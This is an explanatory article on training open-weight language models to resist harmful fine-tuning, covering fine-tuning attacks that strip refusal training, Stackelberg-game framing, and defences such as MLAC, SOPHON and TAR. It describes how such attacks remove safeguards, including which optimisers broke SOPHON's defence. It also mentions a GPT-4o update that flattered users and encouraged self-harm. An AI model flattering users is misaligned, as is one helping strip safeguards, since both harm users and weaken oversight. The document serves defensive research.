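# Training open-weight language models to resist harmful fine-tuning by simulating the attacker

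## Who moves first when model weights are released?

Tamper-resistant training is a family of methods for making the safeguards in an open-weight AI model harder to remove. Anyone can download, run and change such a model. Its weights are the numbers that determine what output it produces for a given input. Before release, developers train safeguards into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with a crime, but people who download the weights can train the safeguards out again. Since 2022, researchers have tried to anticipate this by simulating the attack during training. They measure what the simulated attack does to the safeguard and adjust the weights so that the safeguard survives.

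The problem has become more pressing as open-weight models have improved. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by only 6 to 12 months. A dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model could therefore be downloadable within about a year.

### What a downloader can change

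Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Write $\theta$ for the weights, and let each of $m$ examples pair a prompt $x_i$ with the answer $y_i$ that the person wants. Fine-tuning then searches for a change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, that makes the wanted answers as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

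The computer adjusts the weights in small steps, each in a direction that raises those probabilities. The formula is the same whether the examples are customer-service transcripts or answers to requests that the developer wanted the model to refuse. Safeguards are hard to protect because the procedure that strips them also lets people adapt the model, which is part of the reason developers publish weights.

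Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of memory for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs less. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, with $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. LoRA saves memory by making only low-rank changes to the matrices it adapts, so a defence that holds against those changes may not hold against an attacker with enough memory to train every weight.

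Safeguards in the weights come in two kinds. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but generally leaves in place the knowledge needed to answer them. Knowledge restriction targets that knowledge, either by filtering hazardous material out of the training data or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove what the model has already learned. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model that has undergone unlearning would still lack the hazardous knowledge if someone tricked it into cooperating.

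A company that serves a model over the internet can filter prompts and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts, and patch the model when something goes wrong. These measures sit outside the weights, so once the weights are released, the developer has to rely on whatever protections it trained into them. Casper and colleagues point out that a user who runs the model alone can trivially switch off any filter that came with it. The developer also can't monitor for abuse, because it never receives the prompts. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that the developer cannot trace a given misuse back to its source, and that a fix helps only if downstream users install it.

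Very little fine-tuning was needed to undo refusal training in 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model with refusal training, on 10 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave the model 330 different harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% before fine-tuning to 50.0% after it, and to 80.3% when they used 50 examples. The 10-example run took five gradient steps. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team could fine-tune only through the company's own service, the share rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for less than 20 US cents. Even fine-tuning on Alpaca, a benign instruction dataset, raised the Llama model's rate from 0.3% to 16.1%. The results suggested that refusal training had changed the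 models only superficially. These models are old, but the experiment defined the problem that later defences tried to solve.

### The order of moves

The developer, who is the defender here, moves first by finishing training and publishing the weights $\theta$. The attacker is anyone who has the published weights and wants to remove the safeguard. The attacker inspects $\theta$ and then picks an attack $a$ from $\mathcal{A}_B$, the set of attacks possible within a budget $B$ of training steps, data and computing power. Running the attack produces new weights, $a(\theta)$.

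Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) traces the idea to Stackelberg's work of 1934 on economic competition between two parties who move in sequence. The party that moves first is the leader and the other is the follower. The follower's best reply is whichever available move serves the follower best, given what the leader has already done. Let $H$ measure the harm that someone can do with a set of weights. If the attacker simply wants as much of it as possible, the best reply to $\theta$ is

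$$a^*_\theta \in \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_B} H\big(a(\theta)\big)$$

and the defender's problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; H\big(a^*_\theta(\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) \ge c$$

where $C$ measures general capability and $c$ is the least capability that would make the model worth publishing. Without that floor the problem has a silly solution. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, observe that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise.

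The attacker's optimisation is nested inside the defender's, which makes this a bilevel optimisation problem. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes the solution as backward induction, in which the defender works out the attacker's reply to every possible defence and then chooses the one whose reply does the least harm. Nobody can do this exactly for billions of weights, so the defences replace $a^*_\theta$ with a simulated attacker and improve $\theta$ by gradient steps.

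Suppose a developer is choosing between two models, and an attacker can run either a LoRA attack or a full-parameter one. The first model fulfils 1% of harmful requests as published and 80% after either attack. The second fulfils 5% as published, 20% after the LoRA attack and 60% after the full-parameter attack. The first model looks safer in ordinary safety testing, which covers only the published model. The formula ranks the second as safer because it assumes the attacker will choose the most effective attack, which gives scores of 80% for the first model and 60% for the second. A developer who tested only the LoRA attack would report 20% for the second model, which is accurate for that attack but understates what an attacker could achieve after release.

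Researchers usually solve a narrower problem. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for instance, the defender minimises the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils after an attack, while keeping its usefulness above a set minimum. The attacker fine-tunes the model on a harmful dataset that the defender has not seen, but the formula does not let the attacker choose among different methods. Each such simplification makes the problem easier to solve and the solution less informative about an attacker who can use any available attack.

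A follower may have several equally good replies. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* distinguishes an optimistic leader, who expects the follower to choose the reply that is best for the leader, from a pessimistic leader, who plans for the worst one. The distinction makes no difference with the attacker described above, because all of that attacker's best replies do the same harm. It matters when the attacker's goal is narrower than the range of harms the defender wants to prevent. For example, an attacker who wants one kind of hazardous knowledge may not care whether the attack also restores another.

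A defender who publishes weights makes a commitment, meaning a choice that the other side can observe and the defender cannot take back. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can publish a better-defended version later, but doing so does not remove the old copies.

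The attacker makes no comparable commitment. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose the data, training objective, optimiser, schedule and number of updates after the weights are released. A failed attack uses some computing time, but the attacker can then start again from a clean copy. Leader-follower models are common in computer security, and the leader is sometimes less exposed. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) applies such a model to systems whose defender announces a strategy in advance and then keeps changing the system's configuration, whereas a published file of weights does not change. Whether moving first helps or hurts depends on the game, but here the attacker can study the finished defence for as long as they like.

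### What the attacker needs, and what the attacker can spend

So far $H$ has stood for harm in general. Zloczower and colleagues split it into two conditions, and an attack must meet both. The attacked model has to comply with harmful requests, and it has to keep its general capability, because a model that agrees to everything but produces gibberish is useless.

This gives the defender two ways to succeed. The model can refuse harmful requests even after the attack, or it can comply but lose its general ability because of the attack, which researchers call self-destruction. The formula allows both because the floor $c$ applies to $\theta$, the model that honest users download, and not to the attacked model $a(\theta)$. Judging whether an attack worked therefore requires measuring both harmfulness and general capability on the same attacked weights.

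The attacker's budget needs a limit, because otherwise the defender always loses. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues set the upper limit well below the computing power used for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of fragments of text. They reason that an attacker with a significant fraction of that computing power could train a model without safeguards from scratch, so protecting the published weights would not stop them.

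That argument is sound, but it excludes only the largest fine-tuning budgets. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. A pre-training run is vastly longer, and the argument about training from scratch gives no reason to set the limit as low as 500 steps. The relevant budget is that of the best-equipped person willing to do the work and share the result, rather than that of an average attacker. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because such models are expensive to run and fine-tune. They also note that one tampered copy, once shared, can reach a large number of users.

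Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, treat safeguard durability as a security problem, in which the developer must stop every attacker within the stated limits. That is a much higher bar than checking whether a typical user might remove a safeguard by accident. They call a safeguard durable if nobody can remove it by modifying the weights, or if doing so is significantly harder than usual. They accept limits as long as the developer states them and tests up to them. They compare this to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

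Nearly all work in this literature assumes that the attacker changes the weights only by fine-tuning, so the results cover only fine-tuning. People who hold a model can also prune parts of it, merge it with another model or compress it, and Casper and colleagues list all of these among the changes that can damage safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues also exclude attacks that rely only on cleverly worded prompts.

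### How researchers measure the outcome

For refusal safeguards the usual measure of harm is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of harmful requests fulfilled}}{\text{number of harmful requests in the test set}}$$

A second language model normally judges whether a response fulfills the request. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, the judge scores each response from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counts as fulfilled, so a partly helpful answer counts as a refusal. Zloczower and colleagues instead average a judge's scores between 0 and 1, so a result of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that the model fulfilled half of the requests. This difference alone makes it risky to compare figures across papers.

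Knowledge restriction needs a different test, and the standard one is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues built from multiple-choice questions written by specialists. Later papers use a version with 3,668 questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing yields about 25%, and a defender hopes the model will still score near that level after an attack. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. They don't ask for weapons instructions, so the team could publish the test without releasing the hazardous knowledge itself.

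Researchers most often measure general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of roughly 14,000 questions across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Tamirisa and colleagues use the hazardous WMDP subject as the forget set, the material the model should not know, and the unrelated parts of MMLU as the retain set, the material it should keep. A model that answered at random would score about 25% on both tests.

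Li and colleagues argue that a high WMDP score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. They also argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but this claim has held up less well. In their 2024 tests of defended models, Qi and colleagues found that WMDP accuracy was sometimes uncorrelated with whether a model had unlearned the material, so a model that scores near 25% may still have the knowledge in its weights.

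## How can a model be trained against fine-tuning that has not happened yet?

Defenders borrow their method from meta-learning, a branch of machine learning that trains models to pick up new tasks quickly. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced its best-known technique, called MAML. MAML is used to find starting weights from which a few steps of fine-tuning give good results on a new task, whereas defenders want starting weights from which fine-tuning on a harmful task gives bad results. Both require knowing how the outcome of fine-tuning depends on the starting weights.

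### Turning meta-learning around

MAML runs two loops. The inner loop copies the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tunes the copy on some task $i$. The outer loop tests the fine-tuned copy on fresh examples from the same task, then adjusts the original $\theta$ so that the next copy will do better. With a single inner step of size $\eta$, the outer loop solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

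where a loss $L$ is a number that falls as the model's answers improve, and $\nabla L$ is its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. The copies are disposable. Only $\theta$ survives, and Finn and colleagues describe the result as a model that is easy to fine-tune.

To turn this into a defence, the developer makes the inner loop a simulated attack on harmful data and reverses the sign of the outer loss. Let $\theta_K$ be the weights after $K$ attack steps. The developer then solves

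$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_K)$$

where $L_{\text{keep}}$ measures performance on the tasks that the model should still do well, and $\lambda$ sets how much the defence counts against them. Here $L_{\text{keep}}$ takes the place of the hard floor on capability in the leader's problem.

The reversal loses a useful property of MAML. In an experiment on fitting sine curves, Finn and colleagues trained a model to do well after one fine-tuning step and found that it kept improving over further steps, which served the same goal as the outer loop. In a defence, every step after the $K$th works against the outer loop's goal, and the objective does not constrain how the model behaves after those steps.

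### The gradient through K simulated steps

The outer loop needs the gradient of a loss at $\theta_K$ with respect to $\theta$, which is $K$ steps away. Write the simulated attack as

$$\theta_0 = \theta, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla L(\theta_k)$$

and suppose the developer shifts $\theta_k$ by a tiny amount $\delta$. The shift carries over to $\theta_{k+1}$, but it also changes the gradient that the attacker follows at that step. The change in the gradient is $\mathbf{H}_k\delta$, where $\mathbf{H}_k$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at $\theta_k$. (The bold letter keeps it apart from $H$, the measure of harm.) So the shift in $\theta_{k+1}$ is

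$$\delta - \eta \mathbf{H}_k \delta = (I - \eta \mathbf{H}_k)\,\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each further step multiplies the shift by another such factor. For any outer loss $F$, the chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta F(\theta_K) = (I - \eta \mathbf{H}_0)(I - \eta \mathbf{H}_1)\cdots(I - \eta \mathbf{H}_{K-1})\,\nabla F(\theta_K)$$

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) derive the same product in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*. The calculation starts with the gradient at the attacked weights, at the right end of the product, and carries it back one step at a time to the weights the developer controls.

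A model with two weights illustrates the effect of the product. Suppose the attacker's loss is a bowl, steep along the first weight and shallow along the second, with $\eta$ times the curvature equal to 0.5 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Each attack step multiplies a shift in the first weight by 0.5 and a shift in the second by 0.99. After 16 steps, about 0.0015% of the first shift and about 85% of the second remain. The attack would erase almost all of any change the defender made to the first weight, so the full gradient puts nearly all of the defender's update into the second.

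### What the first-order approximation drops

The first-order approximation replaces the whole product with the identity matrix:

$$\nabla_\theta F(\theta_K) \approx \nabla F(\theta_K)$$

In practice the developer runs the simulated attack, computes the gradient at the attacked weights, and applies it to the original weights as if it had been computed there. In the example with two weights, both now get a factor of 1, so the gradient no longer reflects which changes the attack would undo. Nichol and colleagues describe the approximation as treating the inner loop's steps as constants. In terms of the leader-follower game, each update accounts for where the attacker ended up, but not for how a different defence would have changed that. The defender still adapts to the attacker's response between updates, because it reruns the attack after each one.

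The loss of information is easiest to see with one attack step. For small $\eta$, and with subscripts marking which loss each Hessian belongs to, the full gradient is roughly

$$\nabla F - \eta\, \mathbf{H}_F \nabla L - \eta\, \mathbf{H}_L \nabla F$$

with everything evaluated at the original weights. The first-order version keeps the first two terms and drops the third, which describes how the starting weights steer the attack. Nichol and colleagues show that when $F$ and $L$ are the same loss on different random batches of data, the two curvature terms are equal on average. The approximation then keeps half of the curvature effect and points in a sensible direction. That argument still works if the defender simply flips the sign of the attacker's loss. It fails if the defender uses a different kind of loss, and it was only ever an argument about short attacks with small steps.

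Finn and colleagues tested the approximation on image recognition, where a model had to tell apart five new classes of picture. With one example per class, accuracy was 48.07% with the approximation and 48.70% with the full gradient. With five examples per class, it was 63.15% and 63.11%. Dropping the second derivatives also made the computation about 33% faster. Finn and colleagues partly explain the similar accuracy by the fact that networks of the type they used are almost linear over short distances, so their second derivatives are often close to zero. These results are good evidence for small networks and a cooperative goal, but weaker evidence for a defence, which has to withstand many training steps by an attacker. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that the approximation has a bias that cannot be removed.

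Developers of large models have used it anyway, mainly to save memory. To work backwards through an attack, the computer needs a record of every step. *PERK* (2025), which applies meta-learning to reasoning over long documents, notes that the memory required grows in proportion to the number of steps. As a compromise, it runs the whole inner loop but differentiates through only the last few steps.

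Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, describe a standard way to save memory, which is to store only the weights and the optimiser's state at each step and recompute most intermediate results when needed. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights, at 4 bytes per number, one step still takes 96 gigabytes and 16 steps take about 1.5 terabytes. The graphics processors in their tests had about 80 gigabytes each. For models of a billion parameters and up, Kemaev and colleagues found that standard implementations needed more than ten times the available memory. Their rearrangement of the calculation cut memory use by up to a factor of ten.

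In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues used the first-order approximation for language models because differentiating through the attack might not be feasible. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, have since computed exact gradients through thousands of training steps for models with billions of parameters. Their method saves the model's state at a few points in training and recomputes the steps between them, so storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But they found that exact gradients through ordinary training runs were often infinite and generally unhelpful, so they had to redesign the training routine to make its result change smoothly with small changes in its settings. A defender could smooth the simulated attack in the same way, though a real attacker has no reason to use a smoothed routine.

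### Task blocking and its benchmark

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) was the first work to reverse MAML in this way. It first appeared in 2022, and Finn was one of its authors. Its goal is task blocking. A blocked model should perform about as well as an ordinary pre-trained model on desired tasks, but fine-tuning it for a harmful task should take so many resources that an attacker would rather start from scratch. The paper calls such a model self-destructing, a term that the previous section used in a later, narrower sense.

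Henderson and colleagues compare the model with a randomly initialised one, which is an untrained network of the same design with random weights. Pre-training normally gives an attacker an advantage over starting from that network, and the researchers measure this advantage in two ways.

The first measure is for attackers who have little data. Let $D_n$ be a set of $n$ examples of the harmful task, $\theta^r$ the random weights, $\mathcal{F}$ the fine-tuning procedures that the attacker can try, and $M$ the performance of the resulting model. The advantage of starting from $\theta$ is

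$$E_{\text{data}}^{n}(\theta) = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

Suppose training on 50 examples brings an ordinary pre-trained model to 80% accuracy and a random network to 60%. The pre-trained model's advantage is 20 percentage points, and a successful defence would cut it to zero or below. Each accuracy is the attacker's best result from many attempts, so a defence does not score better for surviving attacks with badly chosen settings.

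If data is plentiful, even a random network may eventually learn the task, and what pre-training saves is computing power. The second measure fixes a target performance $p$ and compares the computing cost of reaching it:

$$E_{\text{compute}}^{p}(\theta) = \text{cost}(\theta^r, p) - \text{cost}(\theta, p)$$

The defender again wants zero or less, which would mean the published weights give an attacker no advantage on the harmful task over starting from a random network. For a large language model, this is far more than most defenders hope for, because an attacker without the weights would have to repeat all of pre-training. Henderson and colleagues tested only the data measure and left the amount of computation to later work.

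Task blocking also requires the developer to know in advance which use to block and to have data for that use. Henderson and colleagues compare this to red-teaming, in which a security team plays the attacker. They acknowledge that collecting harmful data carries its own risks and that choosing which tasks to block is a value judgement.

### Meta-learned adversarial censoring

Their training method is meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. It divides the model into a feature extractor, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and an output layer, which turns those numbers into an answer. The extractor has weights $\theta$. The desired task has an output layer $w_d$, and the simulated attacker has its own output layer $w_h$ for the harmful task, along with its own learning rate $\alpha_h$, which sets the size of its steps. Training repeats these operations:

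1. Sample an attack procedure, such as $K$ steps of Adam.
2. Draw a batch of desired-task data, a batch of harmful data for each attack step, and a separate harmful batch for scoring.
3. Run the attack on a copy of the extractor and of $w_h$, keeping the weights from every step. This is the inner loop.
4. Score each attacked copy on the separate harmful batch, which gives the losses $\ell^h_1, \dots, \ell^h_K$.
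5. Score the unattacked model on the desired task, which gives the loss $\ell^d$.
6. Update the extractor to lower $\ell^d$ and raise the average harmful loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta \Big( \ell^d - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^h_k \Big)$$

7. Update $w_h$ and $\alpha_h$ in the opposite direction, to lower the average harmful loss.
8. Update $w_d$ to lower $\ell^d$.

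The minus sign in step 6 reverses MAML. The average covers all $K$ steps because an attacker can stop whenever the model is good enough, so the defence has to hold at every step. The $\ell^d$ term serves as the capability floor.

Step 7 makes the simulated attacker stronger as training proceeds. In MLAC, the attacker begins each round with an output layer already fitted to the current extractor and a learning rate tuned to do damage quickly. If it started each round with a random output layer and an arbitrary learning rate, it would waste its first few steps, and the defender could score well just by exploiting that.

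The reversed loss creates a loophole when the harmful task has only two possible answers. The loss is highest when the model is confidently wrong, but a model that gives the wrong answer 95% of the time is as useful as one that gives the right answer 95% of the time, because the attacker can swap the labels. Henderson and colleagues close the loophole with a calibration step. Before computing each $\ell^h_k$, they fit a small linear map $W$, with entries between −1 and 1, that makes the attacked model's outputs predict the correct labels as well as possible. If the model has flipped the labels, $W$ flips them back and the harmful loss falls, so the defender gains nothing from the flip.

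Calibration also limits how far the defender can raise the loss. One permitted choice is $W = 0$, which gives both answers a probability of one half and a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Since $W$ is the best available map, the calibrated loss for a two-answer task can never exceed that figure. The defender therefore does best when the model's outputs carry no usable information about the answer.

### The experiment with biographies

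Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a language model with about 4 million parameters, which was small even for 2022. They used data from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a study of gender bias in models that predict a person's occupation from an online biography. The dataset contains 397,340 biographies, each labeled with one of 28 occupations and a binary gender, according to *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019). The desired task was to identify the person's occupation, and the task to block was to identify their gender. The blocked task stands in for the concern that a government might use a language model to identify members of a persecuted group from their writing.

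A randomly initialised network learned to identify gender from the original biographies with more than 90% accuracy after seeing ten examples, so pre-training gave almost no advantage for a defence to remove. Henderson and colleagues therefore replaced the gendered pronouns with "they" and "their", so that a model had to rely on subtler clues. They then ran 50,000 steps of MLAC training.

The test attackers were much stronger than the simulated one. Each ran 50 fine-tuning trials, searching over learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers to freeze. Each could also choose its settings using the full evaluation set, which a real attacker with little data would not have. The researchers repeated the search six times with different random seeds and samples of training data.

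After these attacks, the MLAC model identified gender about as well as a random network did, at every amount of data tested. Henderson and colleagues compared this with adversarial censoring, an older method that removes information from the model without simulating any fine-tuning. It is the same as MLAC with $K = 0$ and no calibration, and gave no visible protection. With $K = 16$, the blocked model performed close to the random network, even though the test attackers could take up to 1,000 steps, more than 60 times as many as the defender had simulated. Calibration helped only modestly, averaged over runs with 0, 4 and 16 inner steps.

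The comparison with $K = 0$ is the most informative part of the experiment because both methods trained against the same harmful task on the same model. The difference in their results therefore supports the claim that simulating the fine-tuning produced the resistance. The result for 1,000 steps is more surprising. Henderson and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that training moves the model to a poor local optimum for the harmful task, which small steps cannot easily improve on or leave. They point out that an attacker could escape by resetting part of the network, but would lose some of the benefit of pre-training.

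"Near random" here means near a randomly initialised network that has had the same fine-tuning, which is not the same as guessing. It also cannot mean that the model has lost all information about gender, because gender and occupation overlap in this data. About 93% of the dietitians, for example, have the same gender label, so a model that still recognises dietitians has a good clue to the gender label of their biographies.

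With few examples, the blocked model learned the desired task, identifying professions, better than an ordinary BERT-tiny did. The comparison favored the blocked model because MLAC had already trained it on professions, but the result does show that a model's weights can block one task and keep another. Henderson and colleagues did not test whether such a model would still adapt to tasks that its developer had not thought of.

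A language model that refuses to help with a crime is much harder to protect. Its harmful outputs are long texts with many acceptable versions, and there is no simple equivalent of checking for flipped labels. Its developer also has to preserve thousands of abilities, many closely related to the ones the developer wants to block. The attackers in this experiment drew their examples from the same set of biographies as the defender, so the results are only weak evidence of how the defense would work against an attacker with different data. Henderson and colleagues list larger models, related datasets and other forms of fine-tuning, such as adapters, as future work.

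### SOPHON: image classifiers and diffusion models

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to image classifiers and to diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. It alternates between two kinds of update. One simulates fine-tuning on a restricted dataset and adjusts the model so that this fine-tuning gives worse results. The other trains on the original data to preserve the model's normal ability. The simulated attacker takes 50 steps of Adam, with learning rates and batch sizes drawn at random from common values. Deng and colleagues use the first-order approximation to save computation, and acknowledge that it may make the method less accurate.

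Their main technical addition concerns the reversed loss. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Its gradient shrinks as the model improves, which lets ordinary training settle down. A defender who maximises it gets the opposite: the worse the model does, the larger the gradient becomes, and training can blow up. Deng and colleagues replace it with losses whose gradients shrink as the defence succeeds. For classifiers, one option is the inverse cross-entropy,

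$$-\log(1-\hat{y})$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the probability given to the right answer. It approaches zero as $\hat{y}$ does. Another option pushes the model towards giving every class the same probability. That version needs no labels, but it blocks every classification task on the restricted images, while inverse cross-entropy blocks only the labelled one. For diffusion models, they train the network to predict no noise at all, so that it leaves restricted images noisy.

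In the main test, Deng and colleagues took a classifier trained on ImageNette, a set of ten easy image classes, and blocked it from learning CIFAR-10, another ten-class image set. They gave each model 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, or 5,000 steps. The unprotected model reached about 85% accuracy when all its weights were fine-tuned, and a network trained from scratch reached 62.7%. The protected model stayed between 10.4% and 15.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy on ImageNette fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%. After the same number of passes, a diffusion model blocked from learning celebrity faces had an error of 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

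On the CIFAR-10 test, SOPHON met Henderson and colleagues' benchmark, because an attacker would have done better starting from random weights. But that result comes from attacks that used momentum, an optimiser with a fixed learning rate. Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam adapt the step size to each weight, and the protected model's accuracy was still rising under these optimisers when the test ended. Deng and colleagues let those attacks run for another 30 passes. Adadelta reached 78.8% and Adam 75.6%, both well above training from scratch. Adagrad averaged 49.8%, with large differences between runs. The attacks took roughly ten times as long to converge as training from scratch, so the defence still slowed attackers, but it had not made the pre-trained weights useless.

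SOPHON had simulated attacks with Adam, so an unfamiliar optimiser cannot explain why Adam got through. The attack lasted about 12,500 steps, compared with 50 in the simulation. The curvature of the loss may explain why momentum did so much worse. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses resistance to fine-tuning through the condition number $\kappa$ of the Hessian, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. This is roughly the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. For gradient descent with a fixed step size on a bowl-shaped loss, theory guarantees only that each step multiplies the remaining error by at most about $1 - 1/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 100$, halving the error could take about 70 steps. An optimiser that rescales each weight's steps, as Adam does, can avoid some of that delay. *Model Immunization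 Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds that the guarantee is only an upper bound on the error, so a high condition number does not by itself prove that an attack will be slow.

Deng and colleagues ran only preliminary checks against LoRA and left language models to future work. Tamirisa and colleagues applied the simulated attacker to large language models in their method, TAR, which Zloczower and colleagues place in the same family as MLAC.

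## How does tamper-resistance training (TAR) work on large language models?

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, has two phases. In the first, the developer installs an ordinary safeguard, which does not need to survive fine-tuning. In the second, the developer simulates attacks on the safeguarded model and adjusts its weights so that the safeguard survives them. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 and tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They first reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. The results below come from their revised paper, which corrected problems with the data and reports resistance to hundreds of steps. *TamperBench* (2026) cites an assessment that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while tests by other teams support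 only several hundred.

### The initial safeguard

For hazardous knowledge, the initial safeguard is a form of unlearning called random mapping. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which every layer of the network reads and updates. Random mapping trains the model to turn the hidden states of hazardous text into noise. The developer assigns a fixed random vector to each token, then trains the model so that the token's hidden state points along that vector in every layer. If $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the hidden states on a text $x$, and $r(x)$ for the random vectors assigned to its tokens, the training problem is

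$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[1 - \big|\cos\big(h_\theta(x),\, r(x)\big)\big|\Big] + L_{\text{LM}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first term is smallest when the hidden states line up with the noise. $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The developer computes it on the retain set to preserve the model's other abilities.

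Random mapping alone cut the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions in WMDP from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to guessing. Fine-tuning attacks brought accuracy back up to 61.6% on average, so most of the knowledge was still recoverable.

For refusals, the initial safeguard is ordinary refusal training, which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already received.

### The simulated attackers and the outer loop

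The second phase draws its attacks from a small set. For biosecurity, the set has six attacks, which combine three choices of data with two learning rates. The data is biology text from the Pile, a large public text collection; a separate biology dataset; or a mixture in which the attacker starts with harmless text and switches to biology partway through. Every simulated attack runs for 64 steps with the AdamW optimizer and updates all the model's weights.

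Tamirisa and colleagues put the Pile passages that a second language model labelled as cellular biology into the forget set. The defence therefore suppresses a broad area of legitimate science as a proxy for the hazardous knowledge within it.

TAR splits each forget dataset so that the simulated attackers train on 80% of it and the defender measures the outcome on the other 20%. Nichol and colleagues had found that first-order meta-learning works less well when the same batches are used for both.

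Each outer step then goes as follows:

1. Choose an attack at random and run it for 64 steps on a copy of the current weights.
2. At regular points along the way, for example every four steps, measure how far the safeguard has failed. Use the same held-out batch each time.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss at each point and average the results.
4. At the original, unattacked weights, compute the gradient of a second loss that protects general ability.
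5. Discard the copy and update the original weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

With $a(\theta)$ again standing for the weights after an attack $a$, the outer loop tries to solve

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\Big[L_{\text{TR}}\big(a(\theta); D_{\text{TR}}\big)\Big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

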